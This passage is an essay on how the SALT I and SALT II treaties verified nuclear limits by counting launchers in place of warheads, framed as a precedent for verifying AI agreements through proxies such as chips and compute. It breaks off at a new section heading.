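# Counting launchers to limit warheads: the SALT and START rules as a precedent for verifying AI by proxy

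## What the treaties wanted to limit and what satellites could see

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) were the main efforts by the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. The talks began in 1969 and led to the first two agreements in 1972. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that New START, the last of these treaties, expired in 2026 and that nothing has replaced it.

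Each government feared the other's warheads. Through the 1970s neither could count them, so negotiators limited things they could count (silos, submarine tubes, bombers) and wrote rules for converting those counts into numbers of warheads. The number of silos in such an agreement is a proxy, an observable quantity that the parties limit or count in place of the quantity that concerns them.

AI raises the same problem because the concern is what a trained model can do, but outsiders can more easily observe chips, data centres and the amount of computation used in training. For this reason, Baker (2023) studied the nuclear record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and asked whether states could verify rules on large-scale training through mechanisms built into the chips.

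### From launcher to warhead

A ballistic missile takes off from a launcher, which may be an underground silo, a vehicle or a submarine tube. Land-based missiles of intercontinental range are ICBMs, and submarine-launched ones are SLBMs. The reentry vehicle sits at the top of the missile, under a nose cone, and carries one warhead back through the atmosphere to its target. Heavy bombers have no launcher in this sense and carry bombs or cruise missiles.

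When each silo held one missile with a single reentry vehicle, warheads were easy to count. That changed with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. After the main rocket burns out, a small manoeuvring stage called the "bus" releases the reentry vehicles one by one, changing course between releases.

The resulting uncertainty about warhead numbers was large. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a study for the US Congress, reports that the American Minuteman III had been tested with up to seven reentry vehicles but reportedly carried no more than three when deployed. On those figures, 550 silos held up to 1,650 warheads as deployed, but would have held 3,850 if every missile had carried its tested maximum. Warheads were more concentrated at sea, where one Ohio-class submarine, with 24 missiles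 of eight reentry vehicles each, accounted for 192.

A ban on MIRVs would have made it easy to count warheads by counting launchers, and the two sides did discuss limits. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of briefing notes from the Nixon administration, blames Moscow for the failure. On this account, the Americans wanted to limit testing and deployment, which they thought they could check. The Soviets wanted to limit production and deployment but would not accept the inspectors such limits required. This account is incomplete. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had themselves rejected a complete ban on testing and deployment. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons froze launcher numbers but, according to the Department of Defense's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, limited neither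 MIRVs nor warheads.

### What national technical means could establish

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and listening stations, which it uses to check compliance without entering the other state. The phrase entered US–Soviet treaties in 1972, but no agreement of that decade defined it. *Technology and politics*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the Americans left it undefined because some systems were too sensitive to discuss with the Soviets, and because any system left off a list might have gone unprotected. American negotiators usually attributed the Soviet silence to an unwillingness to recognise US listening posts in third countries.

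The protection of national technical means mattered more than the definition of the term. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) explains that in the 1972 texts each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded them. Both sides could continue their existing construction and overhaul practices, even where these happened to hide something. The Soviet Union had once called satellite photography unlawful but dropped the objection without explanation in 1963. The United States made that easier by saying nothing in public about its photographs of Soviet territory until President Carter admitted to them in 1978.

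Analysts did most of their counting from photographs. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University, writing in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), put the resolution of the newest American satellites at six inches to a foot from a hundred miles up. That figure may be unreliable, since Perry complained that published estimates varied wildly, that there was little hard information, and that guesses were unlikely to be challenged. But the exact resolution hardly matters for counting. A missile submarine was more than 300 feet long and came out of one of a few known yards, silos took a lot of visible digging, and bombers needed hangars and long runways. Infrared sensors worked at night, at roughly a tenth of the sharpness, and imaging radar worked through cloud.

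Measuring missiles was harder than counting launchers. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critique of the SALT record, cites reports that American estimates of the volume of Soviet ICBMs were uncertain by about ten per cent.

The United States tracked missile flight tests with radars in the Aleutians, on Pacific islands, on ships and aircraft, in Turkey, and, until 1979, in Iran. From the tracks, analysts could work out a missile's range and the size and shape of its reentry vehicles. They could also count the reentry vehicles, directly or from the movements of the bus as it released each one.

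Telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, revealed what was happening inside the missile. Data on fuel flow, for example, helped analysts calculate throw-weight, which is the combined weight of a missile's reentry vehicles, the device that dispenses and aims them, and penetration aids such as decoys. Telemetry was also the easiest source of information to lose, because a missile's owner can encrypt the radio signal, or record the data on a tape and recover the tape after the flight. To block satellite photography, a state must attack the satellite or use camouflage, which often fails. The Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s.

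### Why the warheads stayed out of sight

None of these instruments could observe the warheads on a deployed missile. The reentry vehicles sat under the nose cone, inside a silo or submarine tube, and the missile looked the same from the outside whether it carried one or ten. Perry called the ability of national technical means to tell a MIRVed missile from a similar single-warhead one, or to notice a swap, "nonexistent." Potter (1977) reported a common assumption that confidence on this point would require a detector of high-energy radiation held close to the missile.

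Milburn and Watman sound much more optimistic. They wrote that silos for MIRVed missiles looked significantly different from other silos, and that their command facilities differed too. Both claims can be true. A silo's appearance helps identify the type of missile inside it, but the Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had each flown both with a single reentry vehicle and with several, as Lowenthal notes, so identifying one of those missiles did not show how many warheads it carried.

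Reentry vehicles were therefore visible only during test flights. Analysts could learn the maximum capability demonstrated for a type of missile, but not what any particular missile carried. SALT II later adopted a rule that a single test with multiple warheads made every missile of that type count as a multiple-warhead missile. The Soviets did not at first accept that there was a gap in verification. According to minutes in the Ford Presidential Library, Kissinger told the President in 1975 that Soviet negotiators considered existing national means adequate for verifying MIRVs, while the Americans had proposed several counting rules.

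### Why nobody could go and look

An inspector could in principle have opened a nose cone, but the United States and the Soviet Union had been arguing about inspectors since 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy. According to SIPRI's *Verification*, they first disagreed less about the amount of inspection than about how it should relate to disarmament. The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up weapons, and the Soviets wanted the weapons gone first. In the talks that led to the 1963 test ban, the parties could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, so they gave up on a comprehensive ban and did not prohibit underground tests.

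Perry summarizes the usual Soviet position as holding that any inspection before general and complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage. In 1970 Moscow unambiguously ruled out inspection for SALT. By then the American demand for inspection was partly a negotiating posture. Some US arms control officials had concluded as early as 1965 that they could verify limits on launchers without inspectors, and after July 1968 Washington was privately ready to accept an agreement verified that way.

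The United States also probably would not have gone through with inspection. Perry pointed out that reciprocal rights would have let Soviet inspectors go from silo to silo, tipping up nose cones and studying the fittings at close range. The Soviets had less to gain from such visits because so little of what the United States did was secret. Lowenthal observed that doubts about later additions would remain unless inspections were comprehensive and repeated. On-site inspection of missile forces began only with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

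### Three decisions behind a proxy

Because warheads could not be seen and inspectors were not an option, the negotiators had to decide which object to count, how to convert that count into a number of warheads, and how an owner could show that a particular object should not count. A treaty can get one of these decisions right and another badly wrong.

Lowenthal calls what a treaty counts its "units of account", and he explains the early choice of launchers partly by what the two sides could monitor. A silo is large and fixed in place, while a missile can be kept in a shed. However, a limit on launchers does not cover missiles in storage. Under a limit on missiles, a state that withdraws missiles but leaves their silos standing can secretly put others in.

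Converting launchers to warheads requires a number of warheads per missile, and with MIRVs that number is open to dispute. It could be the most reentry vehicles that a type has carried in tests, the number its owner declares, or a figure that both sides agree to use. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, warned in December 1987 that people tend to treat these rules as technical detail. He said an agreement that looked equal could be unequal if it undercounted the systems that mainly one side had and overcounted those that the other preferred. (The speech is in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988).) The counting rule can also affect how many warheads each missile carries. Lowenthal noted that if every missile counts at its tested maximum, the owner may as well load it to the maximum.

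If a state said that an object should no longer count, or never should have, SALT practice put the burden of proof on that state. To remove a silo from the count, the state had to remove the cables, cut the power connections, blow up the silo and fill the hole with dirt. For a submarine, it could destroy the vessel, cut out the section with the missile tubes and weld the rest of the hull together, or remove some of the tubes and weld plates over the gaps. The other side had to be able to see the result from orbit. Bombers posed a harder problem, because the same airframe might or might not carry cruise missiles.

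### How sure was sure enough

American officials knew that no such rules could be airtight. State Department records show that Nixon's government set up a Verification Panel in July 1969 to work through SALT questions. A few years later, in a paper for President Ford now in the Ford Presidential Library, the panel agreed that even the most elaborate rules could not fully guard against problems with MIRV limits.

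From Nixon to Carter, officials judged verification by whether it was "adequate". In *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), the Carter White House concluded that the United States could monitor SALT II well enough to call it "adequately verifiable". Lowenthal, citing Defense Secretary Harold Brown's 1979 testimony, explains that specialists avoided "verifiability" because it implied an absolute capability that nobody could have, and that they graded adequacy by level of confidence, from high to very low.

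Milburn and Watman offered a sharper definition, though it is theirs and not the government's. Verification is adequate when it "makes the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation." They were optimistic about detecting a secret new weapon, because it has to get through development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only an even chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. This assumes that the stages are independent, which seems generous, since a government that can hide one stage has presumably planned how to hide the others. They were less optimistic about detecting extra missiles of an existing type, and conceded that the Soviets might deploy a hundred ICBMs without detection.

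Under Reagan the word became "effective". Nitze said in the same speech that this meant being sure the other side had not gone beyond the limits in any militarily significant way, and detecting such a violation "in time to respond as necessary." This is very close to the Ohio definition of adequacy. The main change by 1987 was in the means of verification, because the INF Treaty provided for inspectors. Even so, Nitze conceded that the Soviets might hide a missile somewhere. He argued that they could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without detection, and that without those things the missiles would not be a significant capability.

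Both standards therefore tolerate some cheating, and how much they can tolerate depends on the size of the forces. Lowenthal pointed out, in discussing the deep cuts that Reagan proposed in 1982, that the fewer weapons each side keeps, the fewer hidden ones it takes to upset the balance. A hundred secret missiles would have added about 4 per cent to SALT II's ceiling of 2,250 launchers and bombers, but about 12 per cent to the 850 missiles in Reagan's proposal.

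## SALT I, 1972: counting silos and submarine tubes

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first two SALT agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze launchers for offensive missiles, and the two governments meant it to last only five years while they negotiated a more complete agreement.

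### The freeze

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) has eight articles and a short protocol, but it doesn't state how many ICBM launchers either side had. Article I bars both sides from starting to build fixed, land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though they could finish those already under construction. The commentary in *Interim Agreement* (2021), an annotated copy of the text, puts the resulting totals at 1,054 for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet total is an estimate because Moscow supplied no data and American intelligence had to count the launchers. The freeze also ruled out moving a silo, since that would mean starting a new one.

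The protocol does give numbers for submarines. The United States had 656 launch tubes on 41 submarines and could have up to 710 on 44. The Soviet Union could go from 740 tubes to 950, on no more than 62 modern submarines. Each tube above the starting level had to replace either an ICBM launcher of a type deployed before 1964 or a tube on an older submarine. If the United States used its whole allowance, it would give up 54 old ICBM launchers for 54 new tubes and still have 1,710 missile launchers. If the Soviet Union traded old ICBM launchers for all 210 of its extra tubes, it would stay at 2,358.

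Washington accepted the higher Soviet numbers partly because it expected them to keep rising. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* put Soviet production at eight or nine missile submarines a year, enough for 80 to 85 modern boats and more than 1,000 tubes within five years. The administration wrote those notes to defend the agreement, so the projection may be too high. The United States had no comparable building programme to give up.

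The agreement did not limit warheads, MIRVs, heavy bombers or mobile ICBMs, and Article IV expressly allowed both sides to modernize and replace their missiles. According to the annotated *Interim Agreement*, the Americans wanted to ban mobile ICBMs because they would be hard to verify, while the Soviets argued that a freeze should not apply to weapons that neither side had. The American delegation withdrew its proposal six days before the signing and said instead that it would consider any deployment of mobile ICBMs inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

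Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner for SALT compliance, said in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that in about 1966 the United States shifted from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which were easier to monitor. SALT I relied on national technical means alone for verification.

### How much bigger is a 15 per cent bigger silo?

Counting silos does not show how large the missiles in them are, and a larger missile can carry more or heavier warheads. The parties therefore agreed not to "significantly" increase the dimensions of their silos when modernizing them. On the day of the signing, the chief negotiators, Gerard Smith and Vladimir Semenov, agreed that this meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

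Neither man said which dimensions he meant, and the difference is large. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is

$$V = \pi \left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^2 h$$

where *d* is the diameter and *h* the depth. Making a silo 15 per cent deeper adds 15 per cent to its volume. Making it 15 per cent wider adds 32 per cent, because the diameter enters the formula squared and 1.15² is about 1.32. If the owner does both, the volume grows by 52 per cent, since 1.15³ is about 1.52.

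The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study of the Soviet record, quotes Paul Nitze, who had been on the negotiating team. He held that the negotiations allowed the full 15 per cent increase in only one dimension, or possibly some combination of the two, for a maximum increase of 32 per cent in volume. But Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, told President Ford that the two sides had never fully defined whether the limit applied in all directions or just one. He said the 15 per cent figure was a late compromise, reached after Brezhnev accepted a ban on any increase and a Soviet official withdrew the concession the next day. SALT II later removed the ambiguity by limiting the increase in a silo's volume to 32 per cent, regardless of which dimensions changed.

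### The SS-19

The agreement also tried to limit missile size directly. Article II barred the parties from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones. The Americans had in mind the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile and, according to the Department of Defense history, the only one that could threaten Minuteman silos in 1972. Kissinger put the number of Soviet heavy launchers under the freeze at 308, while the Heritage study gives 313.

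The text does not define a heavy missile because the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition. On the last day, the Americans issued their own statement that they would treat any ICBM as heavy if it had "a volume significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service. The Soviets rejected the statement, and the Americans never explained what they meant by "significantly".

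The largest light missile was the Soviet SS-11. By early 1975 the Soviet Union was replacing it with the SS-19. The Heritage study gives the missiles' volumes as 69 and about 100 cubic metres, which makes the SS-19 about 45 per cent bigger, but it went into silos that complied with the 15 per cent rule. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, told Ford that the silo was the same. His colleague Carl Duckett added that some silos were 15 per cent deeper but also narrower, so their volume had gone down.

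The new missile filled more of the silo. A missile 20 per cent wider than its predecessor and the same length has 44 per cent more volume, so using up slack between the missile and the silo wall could account for most of the difference. A silo could hold a still wider missile with a "cold launch", in which compressed gas pushes the missile out before its engine ignites. The Heritage study cites the defence analyst Colin Gray's estimate that this could increase a silo's usable diameter by up to half. The SS-19 used the conventional hot launch, so its size did not depend on this method.

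Kissinger told the meeting that the Soviets were acting legally, and that the United States could do the same with its planned MX missile. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger agreed that the Soviets had not violated the agreement. He said that unilateral statements "make you feel good, but not much else," and pointed out that this one had left the United States worse off, because Washington had accepted its own definition and Moscow had not.

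The Heritage study is more critical of the Soviets. It says Washington had given notice that it would consider any missile above 70 cubic metres heavy, and the SS-19 was well above that limit. This is hard to reconcile with Kissinger's briefing paper, which says the United States never clarified its standard. Kissinger had negotiated the agreement and had reasons to defend it, but he was writing for a president whose other advisers knew the record, and none of them mentioned a 70-cubic-metre notice. They did recall that Melvin Laird, Nixon's Defense Secretary, had once told a senator in writing that light missiles could grow by only about 30 per cent, but that too was an American statement that did not bind the Soviets.

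The dispute arose because the silo limit relied on a chain of proxies. It was supposed to limit the missile's volume, which was supposed to limit throw-weight, which was supposed to limit what the missile could deliver. William Clements, Schlesinger's deputy, thought volume a poor measure because weapons were getting smaller. Fred Iklé, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that was why he wanted a definition based on throw-weight. Kissinger replied that the Soviets would never accept one, but they did in SALT II, which separates light from heavy ICBMs by launch-weight and throw-weight.

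### Questions in private

Disputes like this went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the ABM Treaty established and which also served the Interim Agreement. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, who met privately in Geneva at least twice a year to discuss compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The commission had no judges and could not impose penalties. It also wrote the procedures for dismantling launchers, which took effect in July 1974.

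The record of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations includes a State Department account of the cases. The Carter administration issued the account in July 1979, while asking the Senate to approve SALT II, so it had an interest in showing that the system worked. But much of the account agrees with what officials had told Ford in secret four years earlier.

In 1973 the United States noticed new silos in Soviet missile fields, which became the most direct challenge to the launcher count. If the silos were for missiles, they violated Article I. Moscow said they were hardened launch-control centres, built to protect the crews and equipment that fire the missiles, and that American satellites could confirm this. The silos' communication lines supported this explanation. But the silos also had quick-opening doors like those of missile silos, and the Soviets had not destroyed the old control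 centres.

Colby estimated that it would take six months to gut one of these silos and put a missile in. If the Soviets built one for every group of missile silos, there would be about 150, and converting them all would give the Soviets 9 per cent more launchers than the freeze allowed. The Heritage study later reported Colby's projection of 150 as the number under construction. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that anyone would cheat this way, given the money going into tunnels, underground buildings and electronics. The Americans asked the Soviets to destroy the old centres and change the doors. In early 1977 the Americans concluded that the silos were used for launch control and closed the case.

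Henry Jackson, the leading Senate critic of SALT, wanted proof that the Soviets would never use these silos for missiles. Colby conceded that no evidence could show this. A count based on appearance can establish what an object is being used for now, but an object that could be converted has to be watched over time.

The agreement banned concealment only when it was deliberate and impeded verification, and it exempted existing practices. During 1974 the Americans saw more and more concealment. The Soviets put canvas and netting over equipment at missile test sites, built sheds over the rail spurs at a missile factory, and covered sections of submarine hull. They also made dummy submarines out of rubber, one of which appeared bent in a photograph.

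The Soviet delegation replied that test ranges lay outside the agreement. This was a serious argument because the launcher limits applied to deployed forces and the Soviets had used such nets before 1972. By early 1975 American analysts no longer saw concealment expanding. Two years later the Soviets put a large net over a test silo they were converting, which could have hidden an increase in the silo's dimensions. As before, Moscow denied that the agreement applied but removed the net.

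Graybeal thought the Soviets had raised only one legitimate complaint, about the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos during work on them. Until 1972 these shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet. From 1973, when the Air Force was modernizing and hardening the silos, it used prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Americans said the shelters were only there to keep the weather out.

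Intent was hard to prove, and it did not affect what a satellite could see. The United States cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977, but the Soviets said they still interfered with verification. In November 1978 the Soviets added that the shelters made it harder to tell launchers for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the MIRVed Minuteman III. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and SALT II then barred both sides from covering ICBM silos with shelters that impede verification.

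Removing launchers from the count also caused problems. The time allowed for dismantling old Soviet launchers began when the submarine replacing them started sea trials, and by early 1976 the Soviets were late with 41 of 51. They admitted this before the Americans raised it, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until they had. They kept both commitments, but the delays continued. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* found that of 67 launchers due for complete dismantling by early October 1976, at least 39 fully met the procedures. At the sites of another 20, the work was essentially done, but equipment or debris remained.

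The Soviets in turn asked about 177 empty American launchers for the obsolete Atlas and Titan I missiles. Under the procedures, reactivating a dismantled launcher had to take substantially longer than building a new one. The Americans answered that they had retired these launchers by 1966, before any agreement applied, and supplied some information to show that the launchers could not be reactivated quickly.

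Kissinger's briefing paper found no evidence of violations of the agreement's basic provisions. It also advised against trying to prevent every such dispute with more detailed rules, since too much detail would encourage each side to work around them. The Heritage study concluded nearly the opposite, that the Soviets would exploit whatever the text left vague. The SS-19 supports Heritage, because the missing definition allowed the kind of missile the Americans had wanted to stop. The shelters and control silos fit Kissinger's view better, because no drafter could have listed every cover or door in advance, and the parties found a workable answer in both cases by talking.

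### Warheads under the freeze

The launcher limits held. The 1972 launcher figures below match those in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and the 1979 figures come from the data the two governments exchanged when they signed SALT II. The warhead figures are rounded American estimates from the period and include bomber weapons, which the freeze did not cover.

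| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| ICBM launchers, 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers, 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| ICBM launchers, 1979 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| SLBM launchers, 1979 | 656 | 950 |
| Strategic warheads, 1972 | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |
| Strategic warheads, 1980 | about 9,200 | about 6,000 |

The number of American missile launchers did not change, and the Soviet number fell by ten as the Soviet Union replaced old silos with submarine tubes. Over roughly the same period, American warheads increased by about 60 per cent and Soviet warheads more than doubled.

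Counting launchers did not necessarily cause this growth in warheads. The Department of Defense history comes close to saying it did, arguing that SALT made the arms race worse because the agreements permitted modernization and did not limit MIRV technology. But that mostly shows that the agreement failed to restrain warheads. To show that it caused their growth, one would need reason to think there would have been fewer warheads without it.

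The timing is strong evidence against the claim in the American case, because the United States was already deploying MIRVs when it signed the freeze. The Air Force put its first MIRVed Minuteman III missiles into silos in 1970, and the first submarine with MIRVed Poseidon missiles went on patrol in 1971. Putting three warheads in each of 550 Minuteman silos and leaving one in each of the other 450 raises the total from 1,000 to 2,100.

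The Soviet case is less clear. Soviet flight tests of MIRVs began in 1973, after the agreement, which fits the idea that a state unable to dig more silos will put more warheads in the ones it has. But the Department of Defense history says the Soviets were already developing several new ICBMs when they signed. The United States was also ahead in MIRVs, which would have given the Soviets a strong motive to develop their own even without a launcher limit.

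The freeze probably had some effect through bargaining. According to the same history, the Americans accepted a lower launcher ceiling because they were ahead in warheads and accuracy. Giving up MIRVs afterwards would have left them with fewer launchers and nothing to offset the gap. In August 1974 Kissinger was still asking whether to offer Moscow an edge in total launchers in return for an American edge in MIRVed launchers. Schlesinger dismissed the idea, arguing that more MIRVs would not help if the missiles lacked accuracy and throw-weight.

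But without the agreement, the Soviet Union could have built more launchers and put MIRVs on those too. A launcher limit caps warheads in principle, at the number of launchers multiplied by the most warheads each missile can carry, but in 1972 that cap was too high to matter. Firmage and Henry, in *Vladivostok and Beyond*, calculated in 1975 that the 1,410 warheads then on Soviet silo-based missiles could grow to 6,700 or more by 1985 under the ceilings planned for the next treaty, without any additional silos. Those ceilings included a separate limit on launchers for MIRVed missiles, so the two sides had to agree on how to identify those launchers.

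## SALT II: one multiple-warhead test counts for the whole type

At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the outline of a successor to the freeze. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be MIRVed systems. Negotiating the details took more than four years, and President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979.

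### Limits inside limits

SALT II set four main ceilings for each side, one inside another. The widest covered launchers for ICBMs and SLBMs, heavy bombers, and long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft. It started at 2,400 and would have fallen to 2,250 on 1 January 1981, with a year to finish the dismantling. The second limited launchers for MIRVed missiles and bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles to a combined 1,320. The third limited launchers for MIRVed missiles alone to 1,200, and the fourth limited launchers for MIRVed ICBMs to 820.

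The Federation of American Scientists' online text, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), misprints the second ceiling as "1,320,455". The correct figure is 1,320, which appears in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* and in the records of the negotiations.

The two governments also exchanged figures for their forces at the signing, something they had not done in 1972.

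| | Ceiling | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Launchers for MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Launchers for MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Launchers for MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 608 |

On these figures the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 launchers or bombers to reach 2,250, and the United States 33. *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*, a Time report from the period, put the American force lower, at about 2,150, which would have left the Pentagon room to add weapons. The difference probably comes from old B-52 bombers in storage, since Article VI of the treaty counts weapons in reserve or mothballed.

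In September 1977 Carter wanted the third ceiling set at 1,200, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered 1,250. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of their evening meeting on 27 September records Carter's reasoning. The treaty would set equal limits on everything except the largest missiles. The Soviet Union could keep 308 of these, and the United States had no equivalent. Carter wanted a gap of 120 between the second and third ceilings because a side could fill it only with cruise-missile bombers, where the United States was ahead. Gromyko's number would have cut the gap to 70. The final text set the third ceiling at 1,200.

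None of the four ceilings limits warheads, but the sublimits depend on knowing which launchers hold MIRVed missiles, and a satellite could not see that.

### From one test to every silo

Article II, paragraph 5, and its agreed statements solve this problem in two steps. The first step covers missiles. If a state has flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counts as MIRVed, even if the state has also tested the type with a single reentry vehicle or deployed some with only one.

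The second step extends the rule to launchers. If a state has developed and tested a launcher for a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type count against the MIRV ceilings. A launcher that contains a MIRVed missile also counts as developed and tested for one. So if analysts saw a crew lower a MIRVed missile into one silo of a type previously used only for single-warhead missiles, every silo of that type would count. The owner could not remove a silo from the count by showing that it was empty or that the missile inside had one warhead. Only launchers used for testing and training are exempt.

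The rule overcounts on purpose. It counts launchers by the capability the owner has demonstrated in tests, and the owner is best placed to avoid the overcount, by using a separate missile and a visibly different silo for single warheads. The treaty would have made this easier, because any launchers for MIRVed missiles built or substantially altered after it entered into force would have had to be distinguishable from the outside from launchers for other missiles. Programmes already under way were exempt.

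According to the *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (University of Maryland Digital Archive, 1977), the Soviet account of their meeting on 23 September 1977, Gromyko listed the rule among the big concessions his government had made. Carter replied that it was not a one-sided concession because, as he correctly pointed out, somebody would otherwise have to check every missile. Still, the rule mainly burdened the Soviet side, which had flown its SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 in both single-warhead and MIRVed versions. The American single-warhead missile, Minuteman II, was a separate type from the MIRVed Minuteman III.

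Four days later, Carter raised a gap in the rule. A state could test a new missile with one warhead and then install MIRVs that it had already tested on a different missile. Carter therefore wanted to ban tests of all new ICBMs, while Gromyko wanted to ban only tests of new MIRVed ones. Gromyko acted surprised that the Americans could not tell the two apart in a test. "Since when was the U.S. a technically underdeveloped country?" he asked, in the State Department version. This did not answer Carter's point, because even a perfect view of the test would not have shown what crews installed afterwards.

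The treaty narrowed this gap with a rule about weight. If an existing type of ICBM carried a single reentry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight. In symbols, with *w* for the weight of the reentry vehicle and *T* for the throw-weight,

$$w \geq \frac{T}{2} \quad \Rightarrow \quad 2w \geq T$$

Two such reentry vehicles would use up the whole throw-weight and leave nothing for the bus that aims them. To convert the missile secretly, its owner would need lighter reentry vehicles or more throw-weight than tests had shown. Without this rule, a state could have tested a missile with one small warhead and a lot of spare capacity.

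### Derazhnya, Pervomaysk and Malmstrom

The launcher step was hard to apply at two missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* estimated that in October 1972 the fields had 120 launchers for the SS-11, a missile without MIRVs, and that these might be meant for European targets, though they could reach the United States. Four years later the fields had 180 launchers, all of a type American analysts associated with the MIRVed SS-19. Some still held SS-11s, but the United States did not know how many.

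The Americans had prepared for such difficulties by waiting to propose a rule. According to a paper in the Ford Presidential Library, the Verification Panel had recommended first describing the problem areas to the Soviets and discussing counting rules in general terms. The Americans would draft precise rules only after seeing how flexible Moscow would be. The American delegation in Geneva then asked a series of detailed questions that named the two fields.

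The Soviets answered at the end of September 1976. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* reports that they were ready to count every launcher for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 except those at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, which they wanted to treat as a special case. They said that more of the 180 launchers there held single-warhead missiles than MIRVed ones. Iklé was still pleased, because it was the first time in Geneva that the Soviets had accepted the American position on launchers, and the first sign that they had mixed the two kinds of missile at only two fields.

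If the Soviet statement was true, at most 89 of the 180 launchers held MIRVed missiles, and counting all of them would overstate the number by at least 91, or 11 per cent of the ceiling of 820. The statement is plausible, since the proportions would be roughly as the Soviets described if the 60 launchers added since 1972 held SS-19s and the older 120 still held SS-11s. But the Americans had no hard evidence either way.

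The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of 22 September 1977 records Gromyko offering a ceiling of 820 MIRVed ICBMs, where the Americans had asked for 800. In return, Washington would drop its demands on heavy missiles, and each bomber with cruise missiles would count as one MIRVed unit. Carter then insisted that the 820 include every launcher at the two fields. On 27 September Gromyko told him that the American doubts were "artificially contrived", because launchers for MIRVed missiles had features that satellites could see. He then agreed to count all the launchers at both fields, and asked Carter to appreciate how painful this had been.

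He may have been partly right, since a silo's appearance did help identify the missile type. But the silos at these fields looked like SS-19 silos, and the question was whether they actually contained SS-19s.

The Soviets had a good counter-example in Montana. Malmstrom Air Force Base had 150 single-warhead Minuteman II missiles and 50 MIRVed Minuteman IIIs in similar silos. Soviet negotiators argued that if doubt about what was inside justified counting every silo at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk as MIRVed, it justified doing the same at Malmstrom. This would have raised the American total of MIRVed ICBM launchers from 550 to 700, still under the limit of 820. But it would also have raised the total for land- and submarine-based MIRVed missiles from 1,046 to 1,196. That would have left room for only four more under the ceiling of 1,200, too few for the 24 tubes of the first Ohio-class submarine,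 then under construction.

The signed treaty counts all ICBM launchers "in the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas" and doesn't mention Malmstrom. The type rule doesn't obviously justify this difference, and bargaining seems the better explanation. Gromyko said he was giving way on the two areas because of Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on MIRVed heavy missiles.

Naming the fields also let the negotiators avoid defining what makes two launchers the same type, which the treaty never defines. If all 180 silos were SS-19 silos, the clause was unnecessary because the general rule already covered them. The general rule did not cover SS-11 silos, but the clause covered all 180 silos even if some were really of that type.

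### How many warheads a type could carry

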